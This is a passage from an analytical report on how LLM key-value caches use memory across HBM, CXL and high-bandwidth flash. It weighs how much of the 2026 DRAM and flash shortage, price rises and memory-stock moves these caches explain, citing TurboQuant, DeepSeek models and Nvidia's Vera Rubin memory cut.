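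Sparse attention therefore makes DRAM a plausible place for some active caches, but shared flash is still best for idle ones. Both matter less for the newest compact models. V4.1-Flash's long-range cache for a million tokens takes 0.93 GB, so when the user returns, a server can load all of it into HBM over PCIe in 15 milliseconds.

### Memory attached over CXL

Compute Express Link, or CXL, is a standard for attaching extra memory to a processor over the same physical links as PCIe. Software can read and write this memory with ordinary instructions, as if it were part of the server's DRAM, and several servers can share a pool of it.

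Kiyawat and Skadron argue that CXL avoids a physical limit on other memory. HBM stacks have to sit along the edge of the accelerator, and an H100 has room for six. Each channel of DDR5 needs about 100 contacts on the processor, and the number of contacts is also limited. A single CXL link can connect terabytes of memory without using more of the chip's edge.

Their proposed KV cache server combines three kinds of device:

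- Plain memory expanders store caches and let several GPUs read them.
- Expanders with a processor next to the memory can also do simple work, such as choosing which tokens to attend to.
- The most advanced devices have small processors inside the memory chips as well, and can run attention or the entire decode phase.

Plain expanders suit text that many users share. A prefill GPU could write the cache of a common instruction to the pool once, and the decode GPUs could read it without keeping copies in HBM. For a 500-token instruction on Llama 3 70B, the cache takes 164 MB and each read takes 2.6 milliseconds at PCIe Gen5 speed. For a long document, the link's bandwidth would limit reads, as with any other memory on that link.

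Processors inside the memory avoid this problem because only the results have to travel. Kiyawat and Skadron cite another group's design that selects tokens inside a CXL device, with a reported 21.9-fold gain in throughput at a million tokens. For their own design, they estimate the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 with 32K tokens of output:

| | 19 H100 GPUs | 23 memory modules with processors |
|---|---|---|
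| Memory | 1,520 GB | 1,472 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 63,700 GB/s | 150,700 GB/s |
| Tokens per second | 679 | 1,607 |
| Purchase price | $570,000 | $27,664 |
| Power | 18.6 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Cost per million tokens | $24.24 | $0.61 |

The 40-fold difference in cost depends heavily on the assumption that the hardware rereads the active weights for every token. The calculation divides the available bandwidth by 75 GB per token, of which 74 GB is weights and 1 GB is cache. An operator with 19 H100s would decode many requests together, sharing each read of the weights, so the GPUs would produce far more than 679 tokens per second. The memory modules would gain less from batching if their small processors became the bottleneck.

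The comparison is therefore mostly about reading weights for one request at a time, even though the proposal is for a cache server. Kiyawat and Skadron themselves recommend decoding on GPUs when batches are large. They assume that the memory server's rental price is proportional to its purchase price, and that its modules, which aren't yet ordinary products, cost $12 per gigabyte. They leave out the cost of the GPU cluster's main processors and switches, which favors the GPUs.

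### Why demand for CXL hasn't followed the cache

Plain CXL expanders are much closer to the market. TrendForce's *Overcoming the Memory Bottleneck* lists Penguin Solutions, Marvell and Meta among the companies using CXL to make more memory available for caches. The Japanese flash maker Kioxia plans to send out samples of CXL modules soon, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia Reportedly to Sample CXL Modules Soon* (2026).

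But CXL demand has not grown in proportion to caches, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES found in November 2026. According to its Chinese-language analysis, *KV Cache成長未等比例轉化CXL需求*, where AI operators adopt CXL depends on how much DRAM the server already has and how long it takes to reload a cache.

An operator needs a CXL expander only if the idle caches don't fit in the server's DRAM, and even then flash may return them just as quickly. A CXL device on a full-width PCIe Gen5 link delivers 63 GB per second. Eight flash drives that read 8 GB per second each, the speed Yu and colleagues assume, deliver 64 GB per second. Both take about two thirds of a second to return the 42 GB cache, and flash costs much less per gigabyte.

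CXL memory is better for small, scattered reads and for data that changes often, because DRAM responds quickly and doesn't wear out. Sparse attention needs small, scattered reads, so it could increase demand for CXL. But models that use sparse attention often have smaller caches, which leaves more room in ordinary DRAM.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington tested four servers sharing one CXL pool and found a large software overhead that could limit such systems (Downing, 2026, *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax*). Engineers from OpenAI and Intel also see limits to replacing HBM with CXL where bandwidth is critical (Wang, 2026, *CXL adds memory capacity, but HBM retains its bandwidth edge*). In March, DIGITIMES expected general-purpose servers and rising memory costs to drive CXL demand (*Benefits of CXL in server memory configuration*).

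### High-bandwidth flash

CMX and CXL both leave the accelerator's own memory as it is. High-bandwidth flash, or HBF, would put much more memory next to the processor by stacking flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM chips. SanDisk first proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for one stack of each kind:

| | HBM4 | HBF |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
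| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Delay before a read | 10–100 nanoseconds | thousands of nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Power | 40 W | under 80 W |
| Write endurance | high | low |

One HBF stack could hold 12 of the 42 GB caches and read one of them in 26 milliseconds, as fast as an HBM4 stack. Its read bandwidth would therefore be high enough for active caches, unlike that of flash behind a PCIe link.

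Flash wears out with repeated writes, so Ma and Patterson conclude that high-bandwidth flash (HBF) can't hold caches that change with each query or generated token. They recommend it for weights, which don't change during inference, and for caches of slowly changing text, such as a large code database or a collection of research papers. A system would still need DRAM for everything else.

Yu and colleagues are more optimistic. In their design, new cache entries go to HBM first, and the software moves older ones to HBF only when HBM fills up. Rarely used weights or experts can also go to HBF. For models with sparse attention, the index keys stay in HBM as far as possible.

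The server also changes the order in which it handles requests, first picking those whose history is already on the device. It stops admitting requests when the active caches would take up more than 90% of the available space, so that the caches of paused conversations are less likely to be removed from the device and need rewriting later.

The next table shows their simulation of Qwen3-32B, a model with full attention, on one B200 over about 25,000 conversation turns. Each HBM stack holds 24 GB, and each HBF stack holds 375 GB.

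| Memory | First come, first served | HBF lifetime | New scheduling | HBF lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 HBM | 14,383 s | none | 12,139 s | none |
| 4 HBM + 4 HBF | 15,889 s | 0.5 years | 12,852 s | 8.3 years |
| 8 HBM + 8 HBF | 11,149 s | 1 year | 9,582 s | 13.6 years |

With the new scheduling, adding eight HBF stacks cuts the total time by 21%. Replacing half of the HBM with flash makes this model 6% slower, even though total capacity rises about eightfold, so HBF is useful for a model like this only as an addition to HBM.

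The lifetimes assume 100,000 write cycles, because manufacturers have published few figures for writing to HBF. At that endurance, a server that wears out its flash in one year rewrites all of it about 277 times a day, and one that takes 13.6 years rewrites it about 20 times a day. If the cells lasted only 10,000 cycles, the longest lifetime in the table would fall to 1.4 years. A CMX rack that kept every cache for three days would rewrite its flash only once in that time.

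The gains are larger for GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with sparse attention. Yu and colleagues simulated it on 16 B200s, first with recorded agent sessions and then with sessions five times as long.

| Memory per GPU | Recorded sessions | Time per output token | Longer sessions | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 HBM | 7,959 s | 161 ms | 151,620 s | 151 ms |
| 8 HBM + 8 HBF | 3,853 s | 220 ms | 23,508 s | 282 ms |
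| 4 HBM + 4 HBF | 4,408 s | 258 ms | 27,450 s | 337 ms |

Here, even the system with half as much HBM finishes the longer sessions 82% sooner, because it can keep far more histories on the device and rarely has to reload or recompute them. Sparse attention makes this possible because the GPU reads less of each history. But each user waits longer between tokens, up to 2.2 times as long in the longer sessions, so an operator who sells fast replies would gain less than these totals suggest.

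On average, the simulator's predictions for a system without HBF were within 2% of measurements on eight H100s. Nobody can check the HBF results this way until there is hardware to measure. As of September 2026, designers had not settled how to attach HBF to an accelerator. One option is to connect it behind the HBM stacks, which keeps all of them but requires a buffer to hide the flash's latency. Another is to put it beside them, where each HBF stack replaces an HBM stack.

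## The memory shortage of 2026: how much of it the cache explains

Memory of almost every kind ran short in 2026, and prices multiplied. Data centers buy memory for model weights, training and ordinary servers as well as for key-value caches, and memory makers had cut investment a few years earlier. Longer requests and larger caches, a common explanation for the shortage, are therefore probably only part of the cause.

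### Prices, supply agreements and new factories

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually every quarter. The table shows how much these prices rose for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM. TrendForce's forecasts for the first half of the year come from 葉's *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (2026). Its fourth-quarter forecast comes from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The press estimates, which TrendForce cited, come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

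| Quarter of 2026 | TrendForce forecast | Press estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90–95% | |
| Second | 58–63% | about 80% |
| Third | | about 40% |
| Fourth | 10–15% | about 20% |

TrendForce's forecasts and the press estimate for the third quarter together put the price at the end of 2026 at about five times that of a year earlier. This probably overstates the rise for DRAM as a whole. The market research firm IDC estimates that average prices rose 47% for DRAM and 63% for flash in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). In the third quarter, DRAM revenue rose only 24.5%, to $192.6 billion, according to TrendForce figures in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). That quarter's revenue still exceeded worldwide sales of all memory in the whole of 2024, which CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts at $165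 billion.

Estimates of AI's share of memory supply differ because they measure different things. IDC calculates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of DRAM and flash capacity. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a projection that data centers will use about 70% of memory output in 2026, counting ordinary servers as well as AI servers. It also cites reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy up to 900,000 DRAM wafers (the silicon disks that chips are cut from) a month, or about 40% of world output.

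Phone and PC makers get what is left. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reported IDC's latest forecast on December 3:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | | 255 million | 227 million |
| Rise in average smartphone price | | 28.7% | 16.5% |

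IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, when new factories open, and even then it expects AI and server customers to get much of the new supply first. It doesn't expect PC sales to recover even if demand for AI cools, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026).

There are conflicting reports about current DRAM supply. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect leading makers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if the makers are cutting deliveries to smaller buyers while sending more to cloud companies.

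A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, so makers would have had to begin building before the shortage. But DRAM prices collapsed after the pandemic, and the three largest makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, cut investment in 2023 (Nanonets' *Did Google's TurboQuant Actually Solve AI Memory Crunch?*). In June, IDC (2026) described supply as managed, with makers deliberately limiting output and letting prices rise. The analyst Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that the chip industry was still afraid of building too much. Part of the price increase therefore comes from supply decisions that have little to do with caches.

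### Why HBM takes capacity from ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same kind of wafer. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* therefore describes production as close to a zero-sum game, in which each wafer used for HBM is one fewer for phones, PCs or cars.

A wafer also yields fewer bytes when it is used for HBM instead of ordinary DRAM. Everhem's *The Structural Deficit of HBM3E and the Bifurcation of Global Memory Supply* explains that HBM chips are larger than DDR5 chips, partly because they need room for the vertical connections that run through the stack. Suppose a wafer holds three units of ordinary DRAM or one of HBM. If a maker moves 20 of its 100 wafers to HBM, it makes 240 units of ordinary DRAM instead of 300 and gains only 20 units of HBM. Total output falls by 13%, even though the factory processes as many wafers as before.

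TrendForce forecasts that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, the HBM needed to cache one 128,000-token conversation on Llama 3 70B would cost $1,000 to $1,850, while the HBM for a million tokens on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would cost $22 to $41.

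### The argument that caches drive demand

The case for the cache as a main cause of the shortage has five premises:

1. Requests hold more tokens than they used to.
2. Bytes per token don't fall as fast as the number of tokens rises.
3. Servers handle more requests at once.
4. Operators keep caches after the reply is finished.
5. Operators respond to larger caches by ordering more memory.

The quantities in the first four multiply, so a steep fall in one can cancel growth in the others.

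Requests hold more tokens, at least in reasoning and agent tasks. The median model call in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions had about 120,000 input tokens, many times what a short chat needs. The average across all requests is much less certain, and newer models often solve the same problem with fewer tokens.

Whether bytes per token fall fast enough depends on the model. A 2,000-token chat on Llama 3 70B takes 0.66 GB. A coding session of 120,000 tokens has 60 times as many tokens, but its cache could be much larger or much smaller than 60 times that size:

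| Model | Cache for 120,000 tokens | Compared with the Llama chat |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 30 GB | 46 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.7 GB | 5.6 times |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.11 GB | one sixth |

The first two figures assume 16-bit numbers. The cache has grown almost as fast as the text for MiniMax, but not for V4.1-Flash. Much of the world's AI traffic runs on closed models whose bytes per token aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the cache has kept pace with the text across the whole market.

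The evidence that servers handle more requests at once is indirect. Cloud companies are nearly doubling their capital spending in 2026, presumably because they expect use to grow. However, if twice as many requests arrive and new chips answer them twice as fast, the number of caches in HBM stays the same.

Operators do keep caches. DeepSeek stores them for at least 72 hours, and Nvidia's CMX racks are built to store them. In November, DIGITIMES's *雲端LLM大幅帶動KV Cache需求 SSD產品確立開發三大方向* (2026) reported that cache storage was greatly increasing demand for flash drives. Those drives also contain some DRAM. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that TrendForce identifies drive makers as the main recent source of growth in consumer-grade DRAM orders.

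Stored caches add little to demand for HBM, though, and compact models need little flash. A million paused coding sessions of 120,000 tokens each would fill about three CMX racks with MiniMax-M2.5 and about 1% of one rack with V4.1-Flash.

Memory orders need not grow in proportion to caches. An operator who runs out of memory can compress caches, delete idle ones and recompute them later, limit context lengths, or charge more. DIGITIMES found no proportional growth in demand for CXL memory. Operators also can't order HBM separately, because it comes in a fixed amount with each accelerator. Larger caches therefore raise HBM demand only if operators buy more accelerators or chip designers put more HBM on each one.

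Spending figures can also make the growth in memory demand look larger than it is. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending rises by 50%. This implies that memory spending will more than double and other capital spending will fall by about 9%. But TrendForce's price forecasts imply that conventional DRAM will cost about 1.6 times as much on average in 2027 as in 2026. If all memory prices rose by the same proportion, the companies would be buying only about 40% more memory.

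TrendForce's percentages may be too high. SemiAnalysis expects memory to take more than 30% of spending on Nvidia systems by the end of 2026 and more than 40% in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：在英伟达系统中的内存支出占比到2026年底将超过30%，并在2027年超过40%*. Capital spending also covers buildings and power equipment, so memory's share of it should be lower than its share of a server's cost.

### Other reasons data centers buy memory

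Model weights take up HBM even when nobody is using the model. Four H200 GPUs running V4.1-Flash have about 165 GB of their 564 GB left for caches, or 29%, according to vLLM's figures. On eight B200s running Llama 3 70B, the share is 91%. These shares are upper limits on how much memory the caches use, because some of the space may be empty.

Training chips also need HBM, to hold weights, intermediate results and the values that track how each weight should change. Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, has three quarters as much HBM as its inference chip, the TPU 8i. Much of training doesn't use a key-value cache, but some does, because reasoning models learn partly from long answers they generate themselves.

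Demand for HBM depends more directly on how many accelerators companies buy than on what the accelerators store. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM whether its owner uses it for training, short chats or agents with million-token contexts. If cloud companies buy twice as many of these chips, they buy twice as much HBM, even if requests get no longer.

Agents also need CPUs to run their tools, and those CPUs need DRAM. TrendForce expects the ratio of CPU work to GPU work to rise to about 1:1, from between 1:8 and 1:4. If data centers matched this with one Vera CPU per Rubin GPU, each GPU's 288 GB of HBM would come with up to 1.5 TB of CPU memory under Nvidia's original specification. Some of that CPU memory could hold paused caches, but it also has to hold the programs, files and web pages that agents use.

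This demand may explain more of the recent price increases than caches do. TrendForce attributes the third-quarter rise in contract prices mainly to North American cloud companies' additional orders for RDIMMs, the standard server DRAM modules. It links the fourth-quarter orders to general-purpose servers for agents. It doesn't estimate how much of this memory will hold caches.

No one seems to have published an estimate of the cache's overall share of memory demand. TrendForce presents caches as one of two new drivers of demand but doesn't estimate their share. An estimate would require the split between training and inference, the mix of models in use, and the amount of HBM, DRAM and flash that caches occupy on a typical server. Cloud companies and AI developers have those numbers but generally don't publish them.

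### TurboQuant and the fall in memory stocks

If caches were a main cause of the shortage, a method that made them several times smaller should reduce demand for memory. Investors worried about such a drop in March 2026, after Google Research published a blog post about TurboQuant, a cache compression method.

Quantization rounds each number in the cache to one of a few permitted values, or one of eight with 3 bits. Ordinary methods divide the cache into blocks and choose suitable values for each block, so they also have to store the block's scale and starting point. If a block has 32 numbers and these two constants take 16 bits each, they add one bit per number, so a 3-bit cache takes 4 bits per number.

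TurboQuant avoids most of this overhead by combining two techniques, PolarQuant and QJL. It works roughly like this:

1. The software applies the same random rotation to every vector, which spreads large values more evenly across its numbers.
2. PolarQuant separates the vector's length from its direction and rounds the direction. After the rotation, the numbers follow a predictable pattern, so the same permitted values work for every vector and the software doesn't need constants for each block.
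3. QJL takes the remaining error, mixes its numbers together at random and keeps only the sign of each result, plus or minus. This costs one bit per number.
4. When the model compares a query with a stored key, the signs correct the systematic part of the rounding error.

Google reported that TurboQuant made the cache at least six times smaller and gave a speedup of up to eight times with no loss of accuracy, according to Particle.news' *Google’s TurboQuant Claims 6x AI Memory Cut, Rattling Global Memory Stocks*. Nanonets reports that at 3 bits, TurboQuant matched or beat KIVI, an earlier method that researchers often use for comparison. It also got perfect scores on tests of finding one fact hidden in a long document.

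How much an operator would save depends on the format it uses now. A sixfold reduction from 16 bits leaves about 2.7 bits per number. Many servers already store caches in 8 bits, and for them a 3-bit cache is only 2.7 times smaller. Reading 4-bit instead of 32-bit numbers should give an eightfold speedup, but few servers keep 32-bit caches. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests, a server ran slower with TurboQuant than with a 16-bit cache, and TurboQuant's 3-bit versions lost about 20 points on hard reasoning problems. Finding one sentence in a long document is a much easier test, because a small error in the attention weights rarely changes which sentence gets the most weight.

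Investors reacted before anyone had published such tests. Micron's shares fell 3%, Western Digital's 4.7% and SanDisk's 5.7%, according to The Next Web's *Google's new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). Quartz reported drops of nearly 5% for Samsung and about 6% for SK Hynix and the flash maker Kioxia. Western Digital spun off its flash business as SanDisk in 2025 and now makes hard disks, which rarely hold active caches. Its fall suggests that investors were selling the whole sector rather than calculating how much memory TurboQuant would save.

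Demand did not visibly drop afterwards. IDC estimates that average DRAM prices rose 47% and flash prices 63% in the following quarter. These increases are only weak evidence about compression itself, since many buyers had already committed to orders and few services could have adopted the method so quickly. But they do show that any saving was small compared with the rest of the market.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek

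DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1-Flash were a better test than TurboQuant because they were finished models with a smaller cache built in. V4-Pro, released in April, needs about a tenth of V3.2's cache at one million tokens. That is a larger reduction than Google claimed for TurboQuant, yet memory prices rose steeply in the same quarter.

V4.1-Flash followed on September 10 with a cache a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026) reported that Samsung's shares fell 3.5% and SK Hynix's 2.2% the next day. DeepSeek had said directly that it needed less HBM, but investors were also worried about higher US interest rates, and 葉 adds rising oil prices and weak American technology stocks. Most investors regarded the news as a short-term setback. Ha SeokKeun of Eugene Asset Management expected new models from Meta and OpenAI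 to matter more, because they would increase actual use.

Other news caused larger falls. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) attributes the July drop to doubts about a $250 billion financing deal for an OpenAI project and to progress by Chinese chipmakers. Moadel's *SK Hynix Sinks 5% as China's CXMT Aims at Server Memory* (2026) links the October drop to CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker.

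| Date | News | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | TurboQuant | nearly −5% | −6% |
| July 28 | financing worries, Chinese competition | up to −9.5% for the two | up to −9.5% for the two |
| September 11 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, interest rates | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| October 14 | CXMT's move into server memory | | −5% |

These moves are weak evidence of the cache's share of demand. Both Korean companies often moved 5% or more in a day in September, so the reaction to V4.1-Flash was smaller than their moves on many ordinary days.

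### Whether cheaper caches raise total use

Some analysts expect a smaller cache to increase total memory demand, because it would lower the price of inference and lead businesses to put AI into more products. Economists call this a rebound effect.

A token-second is one token held in memory for one second. Average cache memory equals bytes per token times the number of token-seconds that accumulate each second, so if bytes per token fall tenfold, token-seconds have to rise more than tenfold for cache demand to grow. Doubling the number of requests, the tokens in each and the time the server keeps them raises token-seconds only eightfold, so cache demand would still fall by 20%.

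Longer outputs have a stronger effect, because token-seconds during decode grow roughly with the square of a long reply's length. At constant speed, output length would have to grow only 3.2-fold to cancel a tenfold reduction. Faster decoding lowers token-seconds, so output would have to grow more.

Price alone is unlikely to produce a tenfold increase. Suppose that prices follow costs and that the cache accounts for half the cost of a request. Making it ten times smaller then lowers the price by only 45%. Economists measure the response to a price change as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. To keep cache demand constant, it has to be

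**required elasticity = log 10 ÷ log (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × cache's share of cost))**

| Cache's share of cost | Fall in price | Required elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 45% | 3.9 |
| 91% | 82% | 1.35 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.0 |

An elasticity of 1.35 is plausible for a new technology, but 9 is not. A full rebound from price is therefore likely only for services where the cache accounts for nearly all the cost, such as large batches of very long requests on a model like Llama 3 70B. The analysts 葉 cites don't say how much extra use they expect.

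Smaller caches can also make new uses possible. Among DeepSeek's models, this happened with V2, whose context window grew by a larger factor than its bytes per token shrank. It didn't happen with V4-Pro, whose window grew by a smaller factor, or with V4.1-Flash, whose window didn't grow. Users may still fill a window more often when it costs less.

Total memory demand can rise even when cache demand falls. If cheaper inference leads operators to buy twice as many accelerators, they also buy twice as much HBM, and more of it holds weights. Insider Monkey's *DeepSeek Cut Its KV-Cache HBM Need 75% and SSD Need 87.5%* disputes the assumption that AI use and memory demand rise together. Both can rise, but at different rates. The faster caches shrink, the more use has to grow to keep memory purchases steady.

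A shortage also delays any effect of efficiency on purchases. If suppliers can deliver only 60% of the memory a buyer wants, the buyer's needs can fall by 40% before it buys less. Until then, the saving reduces unfilled demand, and other customers take any memory it frees.

### Nvidia's smaller memory for Vera Rubin

Nvidia has faced a shortfall of the memory its Vera processors use, LPDRAM, a low-power type of DRAM also found in phones. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) reports that the three big makers' early plans for 2027 would cover only about 60% of Nvidia's estimated needs. Nvidia therefore decided to halve the processor memory on its Vera Rubin modules.

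Nvidia could build 60 modules for every 100 it had planned if each carried the original amount of memory. Halving the memory per module raises that number to 120. TrendForce concludes that the change doesn't reduce Nvidia's total demand for memory, because the company will ship more modules.

Price may have been another reason. In July, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity as Memory Costs Near 29%* (2026) reported a GF Securities estimate that, without such cuts, memory would make up about 29% (about $610,000) of the $2.1 million component cost of a Vera Rubin system. That was a larger share than Nvidia wanted. If high prices were the main reason, the cut does partly reflect lower demand, because Nvidia would have bought more memory at a lower price.

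The smaller modules leave less room for paused caches near the GPU, so operators have to move them to flash sooner, recompute more of them or choose models with compact caches. This makes designs like DeepSeek's more valuable, even though other kinds of demand may have contributed more to the shortage.

蘇 reports that some PC brands are also considering GDDR6, an older graphics memory, to save money, just as suppliers are phasing it out. TrendForce expects AI servers to overtake smartphones as the largest users of LPDRAM between 2028 and 2030.

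### The case for a later glut

Memory makers have a history of building too much capacity after a shortage. They decide to build factories when prices are high, and the chips arrive years later, when demand may have changed. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists future overcapacity as one of the risks of the current boom.

Several developments could produce a glut around 2028. The three big makers and CXMT plan to add capacity that year, and CXMT wants to sell a denser chip for servers, where profits are highest. Phone and PC makers may by then have redesigned their products to use less memory. If most developers adopted caches as small as V4.1-Flash's, operators could serve far more long conversations with the HBM they already own.

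Forecasts show memory prices rising more slowly but not yet falling. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Investors seem more doubtful. In September, Samsung and SK Hynix traded at about four times their expected annual earnings, compared with 19 times for an index of global chipmakers. A ratio that low usually means investors don't expect current profits to last.

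Fear of overcapacity may prevent a glut by keeping makers from building too many factories. Long-term agreements also make a sudden collapse less likely. Price caps in these contracts apply to nearly half of DRAM purchases, and TrendForce describes some of them as setting a price range. If that range includes a minimum, cloud companies will have to keep paying it even after smaller caches reduce their need for memory.
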